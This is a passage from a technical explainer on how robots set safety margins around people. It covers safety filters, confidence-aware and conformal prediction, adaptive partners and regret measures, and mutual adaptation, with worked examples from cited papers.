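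Separating the proposal of an action from the check on it is easier to transfer. A robot can use a learned model of a worker to decide where to hold out a tool, then check the planned movement with a separate calculation based on how fast people can move and how quickly the robot can stop. If the model is wrong, the tool may arrive in an awkward place, but the limit on the danger still holds because it doesn't depend on the model. The robot also has to carry out exactly the movement it checked, because the check no longer applies if the control software smooths or speeds up the path afterwards.

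## When may a machine reduce its safety margin around a person?

A safety check based only on how fast people can move requires a lot of space. Someone who walks at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.6 m after one second, though most people will stay close to the path they were on. A robot that relies on this can pass much closer, but its safety then depends on predicting the person's path correctly.

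### How a safety filter works

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor while someone is walking along it towards the crossing point. The robot is three seconds from the corridor and needs another two to cross. It can stop at any time before it enters, but once inside it has to keep going.

The most cautious planner would avoid everywhere the person could reach in those five seconds, so the robot would set off only if the person was more than 8 m away. A safety filter needs less room because it accounts for the robot's ability to stop after setting off.

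The filter starts from the same prediction, that the person may walk at any speed up to 1.6 m/s. It works backwards from a collision to find every situation in which the person could move in a way that causes one, whatever the robot did. In the corridor, the robot is in such a situation if it has just entered and the person is less than 3.2 m away. The filter overrides any planned action that would lead to one of these situations, here by stopping the robot at the edge of the corridor. The robot can therefore set off when the person is 5 m away and decide at the edge whether to wait.

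*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes this calculation as a game in which the person tries to cause a collision. The calculation assumes that the robot always senses its own position and the person's accurately. Because hardly anyone tries to collide with a robot, the filter often intervenes unnecessarily. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car trying to merge into a roundabout. The oncoming driver would probably slow down to let it in, but the filter brakes because the driver could accelerate instead.

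A filter that ignores unlikely movements needs a smaller margin. If it could rule out the person in the corridor walking faster than 1 m/s, a gap of 2 m would be enough. But if that person sped up to 1.6 m/s, they would reach the crossing point after 1.25 seconds, and the robot would still be in their way for another 0.75 seconds.

### How well does the prediction fit?

A robot can limit this danger by keeping track of how well its predictions fit the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying around someone who is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading for a known place and prefers short routes. The probability of each movement is proportional to

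exp(*βQ*),

where *Q* is minus the total distance the person will walk if they start with that movement, and *β* determines how strongly they prefer the shortest route. Suppose the person is 5 m from the goal, and the next step is 1 m long in one of four directions. The model then gives these probabilities:

| *β* | Towards the goal | To each side | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
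| 1 | 56% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Other researchers call *β* the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because someone who walks around a puddle the robot can't see is behaving rationally. The robot predicts that the person will stay in a narrow strip leading to the goal when *β* is high. When *β* is low, it allows for movement in almost any direction and keeps further away.

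The robot updates its belief about *β* with Bayes' rule after each observation. If it initially assigns equal probability to 10 and 0.05, one step towards the goal raises the probability of the higher value to 79%, while one step to the side lowers it to less than 0.01%. The robot therefore becomes cautious much faster than it relaxes. The real system uses about ten values of *β* and much shorter steps, so each observation changes the probabilities less. It also gives observations less weight as they age, because someone who has been predictable for a minute may not stay that way.

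Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through the same space. They compared an adaptive drone with one that always used a *β* of 10 and one that always used 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the drone's model, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two did and still arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't in the model, the three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Permanent caution, with *β* fixed at 0.05, was therefore no safer than adapting in these tests, and it took longer. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the simulated drone, though the team also flew a real one around a person as a demonstration.

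### What does the guarantee cover?

The safety certificate for this drone combines a worst-case limit on the drone's own movements with probabilities for the person's. The designers calculate a box around the drone's planned position that it will stay inside as long as wind and other disturbances don't exceed stated limits. The drone accepts a plan only if the estimated chance of colliding with the person is at most 1%.

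That 1% is only as reliable as the drone's model. Even with a very low *β*, the model includes only standing still and walking at about the person's recent speed, so the drone makes no allowance for someone who suddenly starts running.

The calculation can also underestimate the risk. To save computing time, the drone uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the whole flight. If a flight has five moments that each carry a 1% risk, the estimate is 1%, but the true risk could be up to 5%. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning reduces this problem, because the drone can change course as the risk becomes clearer.

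Tian, Sun and colleagues built the same idea into a safety filter that also accounts for the person reacting to the robot. At the roundabout, the other driver may *lead*, choosing a manoeuvre and expecting the robot car to fit in, or *follow*, adjusting to what the robot car does. The robot updates its probabilities for the driver's role and for *β* together. The filter then discards every manoeuvre with a probability below a chosen threshold. It takes the most extreme steering and acceleration among the remaining manoeuvres as the driver's limits, and recalculates which situations would make a collision unavoidable.

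If the driver seems to be following, the filter stops guarding against hard acceleration, and the car may merge into a smaller gap. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, all manoeuvres become about equally likely and the filter guards against the full worst case again. The team reports that the robot made better progress in simulations while staying safe, and that the filter was also less cautious than traditional ones on recordings of real traffic.

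But returning to the worst-case calculation does not necessarily make the robot safe again. If the delivery robot has already entered the corridor with the person 2 m away, recalculating that it needed 3.2 m does not help. It has to detect the mistake while it can still stop. Even at best, Bajcsy and colleagues' simulated robot sometimes took longer to detect a wrong model than the two seconds the delivery robot takes to cross the corridor.

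Faster computers reduce part of this delay. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots using earlier versions of the method handled at most two people and had to move slowly because their predictions took so long. The team's version follows thousands of possible paths at once on a graphics processor and makes 125 predictions per second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves only 1.3 cm between predictions. But the robot still has to wait for the person to do something unexpected before it can learn from it.

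Designs also differ in how much risk they accept. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the planner adds a large penalty to any step with a collision probability of 10% or more, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used. The planner could still choose such a step if every alternative scored worse.

### Letting the designer set the limit

A designer can also decide directly how far a person may depart from the prediction. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, have the robot prepare for the worst thing the person could do within a limit called λ. The robot considers only sequences of human actions that satisfy

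(total squared difference from the predicted actions) ≤ λ.

With λ at 0, the robot relies entirely on its prediction. As λ grows, it prepares for more of what the person could physically do. Suppose each action is a step measured in metres and λ is 1. The robot then allows for the person to depart from the prediction by 1 m in a single step, or by 0.32 m in each of ten steps, which adds up to 3.2 m if the departures are all in the same direction. A designer needs to consider both cases, because the same λ allows for a much larger gradual drift than sudden lunge.

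In this method, the robot first solves a simplified version of the problem exactly, then improves the solution by trial and error. An inner search makes random changes to the person's actions and mostly keeps those that are worse for the robot. An outer search changes the robot's actions and mostly keeps those that are better for it. The robot repeats both searches at every step. They are fast, but they may miss the worst thing the person could do, so the result does not guarantee safety. Solving the original problem exactly was too slow, taking more than an hour in a simulated driving task.

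In simulations with up to ten people, a higher λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. With a low λ, the robot avoided collisions as long as people behaved as predicted, but it hit more people when they didn't.

Christie and Losey also tested the method with 24 people, who built a Lego tower in the middle of a room and fetched blocks from three stations around the edge. A small drone circled the tower and had to stay out of their way. Each participant spent five minutes with the new method and five with an earlier one that only approximates the worst case. With the new method, the drone came within 0.5 m of people significantly less often (*p* < 0.001), and participants rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed slightly more circuits, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

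The study shows that the new search works better than the earlier approximation. It doesn't show which λ is right for people, because the researchers varied λ only in simulation. To choose λ well, a designer would have to know how far real people depart from the robot's predictions.

### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the safety margin using records of past prediction errors. Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be one second from now, and its designer has 99 errors from earlier predictions, each for a different person. To get a margin that is large enough 95% of the time, the designer sorts the errors and uses the 95th smallest. If that is 0.4 m, the robot keeps out of a circle of radius 0.4 m around the predicted position. This circle covers one sixteenth of the area the person could reach in that second.

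This is because the next prediction's error will be the hundredth. If nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from smallest to largest. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. In general, with *K* past errors and a permitted miss rate of δ, the designer uses the error in place (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The method works with any predictor, because a worse one produces a larger margin.

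It does require the past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Errors from the day shift may not be exchangeable with those from the night shift, when people are more tired. Taking 99 errors from ten seconds of a single walk doesn't meet the condition either, since they all reflect one person's habits on one route. The condition can also fail because people move differently when the robot comes closer, a problem discussed in the next section.

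Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over people. If the margin is large enough 99% of the time for nine people out of ten and 59% of the time for the tenth, the average is still 95%, but the margin is too small for the tenth person 41% of the time. That person may be someone who limps or uses a wheelchair and rarely appears in the records.

The 95% is also an average over the sets of records a designer might have collected. A margin set from 99 independent errors has about a 5% chance of being large enough less than 91% of the time.

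The figure also applies only to a single prediction. If a robot makes 20 predictions while it passes someone, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 stay within the margin is only 36%. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a standard solution and count each encounter once, recording only its largest error. They first divide each error by a typical error for that kind of prediction, so that forecasts far into the future don't dominate. The resulting margins hold for the whole encounter with the chosen probability. If the robot can always find a plan that stays outside them, it avoids collisions with at least that probability.

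### When people change

Rahaman and colleagues tested what happens when the records no longer match the situation. They simulated a vehicle driving down a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, and changed those agents' speeds and destinations to create ten new situations. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, using margins from the old records, it often violated the safety limits. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations, even where the margins were too small more often than the 90% target allowed.

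Their own method measures how quickly the other agents move sideways and generates artificial errors to match. It then adds a further margin for the difference between the artificial and real errors. With this margin, the vehicle met the target in all ten situations and was almost perfectly safe. To calculate the margin, the designer needs some data from the new situation or similar ones. Planning was also slow, taking up to half a second per step with the recommended number of artificial errors, while each step in the simulation lasted an eighth of a second.

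*Adaptive conformal prediction* needs no records from the new situation because it adjusts the margin after each prediction. In a simple version with a 95% target, the robot adds 9.5 cm to its margin after every miss and subtracts 0.5 cm after every correct prediction. One miss therefore cancels 19 correct predictions, the ratio required for a 5% miss rate. If the robot predicts one second ahead, its error cannot exceed 3.2 m, even if the person walks at full speed in the opposite direction. A robot that starts with a margin of 0.4 m will therefore miss fewer than 80 times in its first 1,000 predictions, whatever the person does. Over more predictions, the miss rate settles at 5% or less.

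As Rahaman and colleagues point out, this guarantee covers the average over time, so any particular moment may still be unsafe. Suppose someone stands still at a bench, and the robot makes ten correct predictions per second. After eight seconds, the margin has shrunk from 0.4 m to nothing. If the person then steps back towards the robot, the robot can't detect its first wrong prediction until a second later, when it can compare the prediction with what happened. The long-run average will still meet the guarantee. A designer can stop the margin from shrinking to nothing by setting a minimum, but the method doesn't provide one. Someone who deliberately got the robot to shrink its margin in this way could cause more harm, as a later section discusses.

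### Limiting the size of the errors

Ordinary conformal prediction limits how often a person ends up outside the margin, so a miss of 1 cm counts the same as a miss of 1 m. *Conformal risk control* instead limits the average of a loss that the designer chooses, such as the size of the miss. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to set the margin of a safety filter.

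Their filter is based on a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive as long as the robot is safe. Here it is

*h* = *d*² − 1,

where *d* is the distance to the person in metres, so the robot should never come closer than 1 m. The filter allows an action only if

(rate of change of *h*) + *h* ≥ λ,

where λ is the safety margin. Leaving out a small allowance for the time between decisions, a robot 2 m from someone who is standing still may approach at up to 0.75 m/s if λ is 0. At 1.2 m it may approach at only 0.18 m/s, and at 1 m it has to stop.

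The rate of change also depends on what the person does, which the robot has to predict. If the robot predicts that the person 2 m away will stand still, but the person steps towards it at 0.5 m/s, the left-hand side is 2 lower than the robot calculated. A λ of 2 would have covered this error by limiting the robot to 0.25 m/s.

Gonzales and colleagues simulated many encounters and compared the predicted values with the true ones. They then chose the smallest λ that the prediction errors exceeded by no more than 0.01 on average, giving recent errors more weight. They trained a small neural network on these results to choose λ for each new situation, so that the robot would leave more room when people were hard to predict.

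They compared this with a filter that ignored prediction errors and one that kept λ fixed. In one test, a person met the robot head-on and passed it on a random side. In the other, the robot moved through a crowd whose behaviour came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. The head-on results come from 100 runs per method and the crowd results from 500:

| Test and filter | Runs with a collision | Violations of the safety condition | Runs that reached the goal |
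|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, no margin | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| Head-on, fixed margin | 0.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Head-on, adjusted margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |
| Crowd, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

In the head-on test, the fixed margin prevented every collision but usually kept the robot from making progress. In the crowd, the robot had fewer collisions and reached its goal far more often with the adjusted margin than with the fixed one, but it still violated the safety condition about half the time.

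The researchers aimed for 99% safety and acknowledge that they didn't reach it, which they attribute to errors in the neural network. Their theorem also covers only one time step of a tenth of a second, while the head-on test had 80 steps. Even if each step were independently 99% safe, 55% of runs would include at least one violation.

The theorem also requires adding an amount to λ that depends on the permitted chance of failure. With an average excess of 0.01 and a target of 99%, this amount is at least 1, which would stop a robot from coming within 1.41 m of a motionless person. The filter the researchers describe for use on the robot appears to leave it out. They also warn that the margins may be too small if people behave differently from those in the training data. That is likely around a real robot, since the recordings contained only pedestrians.

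### How much evidence is enough?

The number of records a designer needs depends on how rarely the margin may fail. Conformal prediction can give a 95% margin from as few as 19 recorded encounters by setting the margin to the largest error among them. For a margin that fails in only one encounter in 10,000, the designer needs at least 9,999 records, all from conditions like those the robot will face.

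A clean safety record does not by itself justify a smaller margin. A robot that hits someone in 3% of encounters still has about a 5% chance of getting through 99 of them without a collision.

A few hundred past errors can therefore justify a smaller margin only where a miss would make the robot brake hard or someone step aside, not where it could injure someone. The delivery robot can use its prediction to decide when to set off for the corridor, because it can still stop at the edge if the prediction is wrong, but it needs the full 3.2 m before it enters.

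## What if the partner is adapting too?

Most of the margins and certificates described so far rely on records of how a partner has behaved. They become unreliable if the partner changes in response to the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek give a small example in which a single move can do lasting damage. These are the payoffs to the agent:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
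| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 for as long as the agent does, but switches permanently to the safe action if the agent ever plays 2. Another plays 2 for as long as the agent does, and switches permanently to the safe action if the agent ever plays 1. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 in every round. An agent that doesn't know has to guess, and a wrong first move limits it to a long-run average of 1. The most it can guarantee against both partners is an average of 1.5, by tossing a coin before the first round and sticking to the result. Learning can't improve on this, because the move that reveals the partner's type may also end the cooperation.

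Loftin and Oliehoek accept that a partner who never forgives may seem unrealistic when both sides want to cooperate. But they think someone might well retreat to a safe strategy when a new partner doesn't behave as expected.

### A cautious start can make the partner cautious

The same thing can happen in the joining game. Suppose the partner does its part in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move, doing its part if the agent joined and nothing if the agent worked alone. An agent that works alone for ten rounds sees one success followed by nine failures. If it considers only the reliable and unreliable types, it puts the odds against "reliable" at about 4.5 million to 1. But if it joined in every round from then on, it would fail once and then earn 5 every time.

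A ledger of losses can keep the agent from finding this out. With a floor of 90%, the agent tries to join in rounds 10 and 20, and both attempts fail because the partner is copying a round in which the agent worked alone. The agent has to join twice in a row to benefit from this partner's cooperation, and building up enough margin for two possible failures takes 18 rounds of working alone instead of nine.

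Other partners need much more persuading. One might do its part only if the agent has joined in at least half of all rounds so far. After 18 rounds alone, the agent would have to join and fail 18 times before this partner cooperated. Each further round alone adds 0.3 to the agent's balance but also requires another failed attempt, which subtracts 2.7. An agent with a 90% floor that starts out working alone can therefore never get this partner to cooperate, however long it builds up its balance. The designer would have to lower the floor to 50%.

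### Why no learning rule works with every partner

Loftin and Oliehoek's main result concerns partners who always forgive in the end. They start from an assumption behind many earlier guarantees, that the agent can test any action within a fixed time. They call a partner *flexible* if, whatever has happened before, the agent's average payoff from repeating action *e* for *s* rounds differs from its long-run value μₑ by an expected amount of at most

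*c* × *s*⁻ʳ,

where *c* and *r* are constants and *r* is greater than 1/4. The partner who copies the last round is flexible, because a few rounds of joining are enough to show what joining is worth. The partner who looks at all past rounds isn't, because the test takes longer the longer the agent has worked alone.

Standard learning rules can behave this way too. In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, a player chooses the best response to how often the other player has used each action so far. If the agent in Loftin and Oliehoek's example has played action 1 for 1,000 rounds, it has to play action 2 for more than 1,000 rounds before a partner using this rule switches to action 2.

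The researchers therefore define a wider class of *open-ended* partners. If the agent commits to action *e* for good, its long-run average is μₑ after any history. Every early mistake can be repaired, but there is no limit on how long the repair may take. They measure the agent's loss by its *adaptive regret*:

(long-run average from the best fixed action, used from the start) − (long-run average the agent gets).

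The first term includes the partner's reactions to that action.

Their theorem uses a game in which both players choose one of *N* actions, and the agent earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. For every learning rule, there is an open-ended partner with whom the agent's regret is at least

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N* − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With δ close to zero, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

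The proof uses a different partner against each of two kinds of agent. The first kind eventually settles on one action. Its partner acts at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches one particular action whenever the agent has just played it, and otherwise keeps acting at random. That action is the one the agent was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, the agent has at most about a 10% chance of having settled on that action, and otherwise it averages 0.1 forever.

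Other agents never stop trying alternatives. The partner of such an agent knows its learning rule, so it can predict how long the agent will stay with its current action. The partner acts at random for that long and would start to match the agent just afterwards. The agent would eventually earn 1 per round from any action if it stayed with it, but it almost always switches too early. If the agent plans longer trials, the partner waits longer too.

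An agent is also harder to trap if it decides at random whether it will ever settle. With ten actions, the separate traps cause losses of at least 0.8 and 0.9 per round. If the agent chooses between settling and never settling with the best probabilities, the proof guarantees only that it loses at least about 0.36 per round.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no learning rule is good enough for every partner, but its proof uses a partner designed with complete knowledge of the agent's rule. People are unlikely to behave like that partner by accident, so the theorem doesn't show that learning usually fails.

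No computer program could play the partner's strategy against some agents. If the agent may or may not settle, the partner may never finish calculating when the agent will next switch. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that is itself a program. But agents that are certain to keep exploring would still fail, because a program can play the partner's strategy against them.

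The agent can still protect its maximin value. In the matching game, choosing at random earns an average of 1/*N* whatever the partner does. Some learning rules also have guarantees for flexible partners. One allows the time needed for a test to grow, provided it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. If the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, the time needed can then roughly double at most.

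Loftin and Oliehoek suggest replacing the time limit with assumptions about why partners adapt. They first propose that a partner adapts only if it expects to gain by it, and otherwise uses the simplest strategy that does equally well. A partner that is sure the agent will always play 1 would then simply play 1 itself, because it has no reason to prepare a permanent punishment for playing 2. But if it thought the agent was equally likely to favour either action, adapting would be worth the extra complexity.

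The second proposal limits how deeply partners reason about each other. A level-0 player ignores what the other does, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and a level-2 player can also anticipate how a level-1 player will adapt. This rules out a partner whose behaviour wouldn't make sense against any plausible agent. Loftin and Oliehoek don't provide a learning rule with a guarantee under either assumption.

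### Measuring regret when the partner reacts

A poor measure of regret can make an agent less cooperative. The usual measure, *external regret*, compares the agent's payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned if the partner had acted the same way.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show the problem. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Two players who use *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other's last action, earn 0.6 in every round. But each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because external regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a defector. Players who keep their external regret low end up defecting and earn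 0.2 per round.

Liu and colleagues propose *repeated policy regret*, which compares the agent's total payoff with what it would have earned using the best alternative strategy, given how the partner would have reacted to that strategy. Against tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The agent's total regret is therefore 0.4, however long the game lasts.

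The alternative strategy may react to the partner and change over time, which makes it hard to match. The researchers prove that an agent can't, in general, keep its average regret close to zero unless the alternative changes slowly and both the alternative and the partner have imperfect memories. Limiting the partner's memory to the last round isn't enough, because a partner can hold a permanent grudge by repeating its own last action.

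They therefore require the influence of past events to fade. If the last *L* rounds are the same, a difference in earlier rounds may multiply the probability of any action only by a factor between

1 − γᴸ⁺¹ and 1/(1 − γᴸ⁺¹).

One of their algorithms has a guarantee for two players only if γ is at most 1/8, which means that the partner hardly reacts to what the agent does. For example, a partner in the joining game that does its part 80% of the time after the agent has joined must still do so at least 77% of the time after the agent has worked alone.

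Another algorithm allows the partner to react more strongly, but it requires a partner who has a limited memory, changes strategy slowly and always has some chance of taking each action. The number of rounds its guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. As written, both algorithms also use the partner's probability of taking each action, whereas an agent working with a person sees only the actions the person takes.

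The team also simulated a hunting game in which two players earn 1 each if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. Hunting the stag alone earns 0.1. Minimising a simplified form of the new regret encouraged the players to settle on the stag. However, both players used the same algorithm, so the result gives little evidence about partners who learn differently.

### When a smaller margin changes how people walk

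A robot can undermine its own safety data in a similar way. Suppose a delivery robot has always kept 2 m away from the predicted paths of people in a corridor, and 95% of its prediction errors were below 0.8 m. Conformal prediction, which sets a margin from past errors, would give a margin of 0.8 m. But once the robot passes that close, some people will stop or step aside where they used to keep walking, so the old errors no longer apply to them. New recordings would give a different margin, which would change the robot's route and then people's behaviour again.

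Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the margin in limited steps. The robot starts with a margin that the designer knows to be safe. It carries out the same plan in many encounters, and the designer calculates from them a margin *q* that would have been large enough. The next margin then has to satisfy

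next margin ≥ *q* + *β* × (change in the robot's plan),

where *β* is the most that a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the plan.

The difficulty is that the robot can't calculate its new plan until it has the new margin. The researchers solve this with a second limit, on how much the plan changes when the margin does. Multiplying the two limits gives *κ*, the furthest that a person's path could shift for each metre of change in the margin. If *r* is the current margin and *κ* is below 1, the smallest next margin that meets the condition is

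(*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*) if *q* ≤ *r*, and (*q* − *κr*)/(1 − *κ*) if *q* > *r*.

In the corridor, *r* is 2 m and *q* is 0.8 m. If *κ* is 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 m. This shrinks the margin by 0.96 m, so people's paths may shift by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 m, and adding that to *q* gives 1.04 m. The robot then collects new data with this margin before it changes anything again.

Each new plan is safe with at least the chosen probability, provided the robot can find a plan that respects the margin and the encounters used to set that margin were representative. In the experiments, the target was 90% safety, with a 5% chance that unlucky data would make an update miss that target. If those chances were independent, there would be up to a 64% chance that at least one of 20 updates would miss the target.

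The method also needs a lot of data. For these targets, the formula requires at least 150 encounters before every update. For 99% safety, it would require about 15,000.

In one simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, but the car's predictions ignored this reaction. The team's method reduced the margin until it settled at about 0.78 units of length, and the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at least 90% of the time. Without the method's allowance for people's reactions, this rate fell almost to zero in the early updates and recovered only after the margin stabilised. Leaving the region wasn't necessarily dangerous, because this pedestrian always moved away from the car.

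In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 m to 3.8 m after the first update and to about 1 m after the fifth, and it made better progress towards its goal. No drone collided with it under any of the four methods compared, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions. Their proof that the margin settles requires a *κ* below 1/3, so it doesn't cover this simulation, which used 0.6.

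### Starting without a margin

In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), a simulated vehicle starts with no allowance for prediction errors instead of a cautious default. The designer uses the recorded errors to calculate a new margin, moves the vehicle's current margin most of the way towards it, and records new encounters. The designer repeats these steps until the margin hardly changes.

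If the process settles, the final margin is based on how people behave around a robot that already uses it. Binny and Dixit prove that the process will settle if each change in the margin affects behaviour so little that the next change is smaller. Their safety guarantee applies only to this final state. Since the robot starts without a margin, the earlier steps should be run in a simulator.

The experiments compared this method with a single calculation that used the same total number of recordings. Another version also retrained the predictor at each step. In the test with two vehicles, only one used a margin; in the test with three, all did. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there was no collision:

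| Test and method | Runs with a collision | Successful runs | Predictions outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | 43.0% | 57.0% | – |
| Two vehicles, margin set once | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| Two vehicles, margin updated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% |
| Two vehicles, margin and predictor updated | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Three vehicles, margin set once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
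| Three vehicles, margin updated | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Three vehicles, margin and predictor updated | 0.0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

A margin set only once can be wrong in either direction. With two vehicles it was too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three it was far too small, and the vehicles were outside it 40% of the time when the target was 10%. The updated margins were closer to the targets. But in the 200 tests with two vehicles, they led to one collision without retraining and three with retraining, while the margin set only once led to none.

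The process also didn't always settle. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margin stopped changing after four updates but started changing again when Binny and Dixit kept updating it. A designer who stops as soon as the margin looks stable may stop too early.

Both methods assume that small changes by the robot cause only small changes in other people's behaviour. But people sometimes change their behaviour abruptly. A pedestrian may wait at the kerb when the gap to a car looks like 2.9 m and start to cross when it looks like 3 m. No useful value of *β* accounts for that jump. People who meet the same robot every morning may also change their behaviour over several weeks even if the robot doesn't, so last month's encounters may not be a good guide to this month's. Neither paper tested its method with people.

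### Who should give way?

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step to the same side, then both to the other. A robot that always adapts to the person can get stuck repeating this pattern with them. Never adapting avoids the problem only if the person is willing to give way.

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues studied this choice in 2016, in *Formalizing human-robot mutual adaptation*. A person and a robot had to agree on which way to turn a table to carry it through a door. One way was better for the team, but people often began with the other. The robot estimated how likely the person was to switch after a disagreement. It kept to the better way with people who seemed willing to adapt, and gave in to those who insisted. The experiments suggested that teams were more effective with this robot than with one that only followed the person, and that people continued to trust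 it.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to insist on its own way of doing a task, and its partner is equally likely to be adaptable or insistent. An adaptable person switches to the robot's way after 70% of disagreements, and an insistent person after 10%. The team scores 5 points per round doing it the robot's way, 4 doing it the person's way, and nothing when they disagree. Insisting for one round gives up 4 points for a 40% chance of gaining 1 point in every later round, so it raises the expected total only if more than ten rounds remain afterward. If the person has already refused twice, the chance that they are adaptable is only 10%. Another attempt would then have a 16% chance of success and would need more than 25 later rounds to be worthwhile.

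An agent can also learn when to take the lead by training with partners who adapt. Two agents that learn together from scratch often develop signals that nobody else understands. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues avoid this in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026) by training one level at a time, much as Loftin and Oliehoek's second proposal suggests. They used a version of Overcooked in which two players must prepare one of three recipes together without discussing it.

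The level-0 players follow fixed strategies. The level-1 players train with them and learn to wait until their partner's choice of recipe becomes clear. The level-2 agent then trains with level-1 players, whose strategies no longer change. It learns that they will wait for it, so it commits to a recipe first.

The researchers tested this agent with eight simulated adaptive partners it hadn't met before. Over ten rounds of five games each, it succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the best of four other methods. Agents trained by those methods often kept switching recipes along with their partner without settling on one. With 25 games per round, the level-2 agent's success rates with individual partners average 98%, although the paper's text gives 93.5%. The best alternative averaged 64.5%.

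*NestRL*, the extended version of this work, also reports a study with 25 people, who succeeded more often with the level-2 agent than with the alternatives and found it more responsive. It also proves that nested training doesn't create private signals if three conditions hold: the level-0 strategies contain none, each level stays fixed while the next one learns, and a single strategy can work well with every partner in the training group.

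The agent tends to commit to a recipe first, which works well with partners who wait. If the partner also commits first, the two may choose different recipes, and then one of them has to switch. *NestRL* doesn't model partners who reason at level 3 or above, and it acknowledges that people may adapt without this kind of reasoning.

### May an agent steer people?

An agent that can predict how people will adapt can also choose actions to make them adapt. *NestRL* presents this as an advantage, because the agent can steer both players towards a recipe they can complete together. Liu and colleagues describe a line of research, called *opponent shaping*, on algorithms that influence what other players learn to do.

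An agent that adapts to people may learn to exploit their willingness to cooperate. A robot that estimates who will give way can save time by insisting on its own route with those people. An accommodating worker then steps aside all day, while a stubborn one always gets the shorter route. The team's total payoff may still rise, but the total doesn't show which workers are worse off. Someone may also prefer a particular recipe or way of carrying a table for reasons the designer left out of the payoffs, such as a sore shoulder.

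One reply is that some influence is unavoidable. People walk differently around a robot that passes at 1 m than around one that passes at 2 m, whether or not its designer thought about this, and ignoring the effect makes the robot's predictions worse.

That is a good argument for modelling people's reactions, but it doesn't justify every use of the model. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method decides how much extra room to leave by estimating how strongly people react. A robot could use the same estimate to find out how closely it must pass to make someone step aside. If its objective counts only its own travel time, it will pass that closely whenever doing so saves time.

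Designers can therefore let the agent predict the person's reactions while limiting what it may gain from them. They can count the person's delay and effort as well as the robot's, and record how often each person gives way. The robot can also show its intention early, by slowing down or saying which way it wants to turn the table, so the person has time to refuse. If the person refuses, the robot should respect that decision, even when its model predicts they would give in after one more try.

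## What if the partner takes advantage of the agent?

An agent that adapts to people also gives them a way to influence it. Someone can behave well until the agent becomes less cautious, then take advantage of it when more is at stake. If the agent always gives way, people can profit from its caution without deceiving it.

### Pushing past a cautious machine

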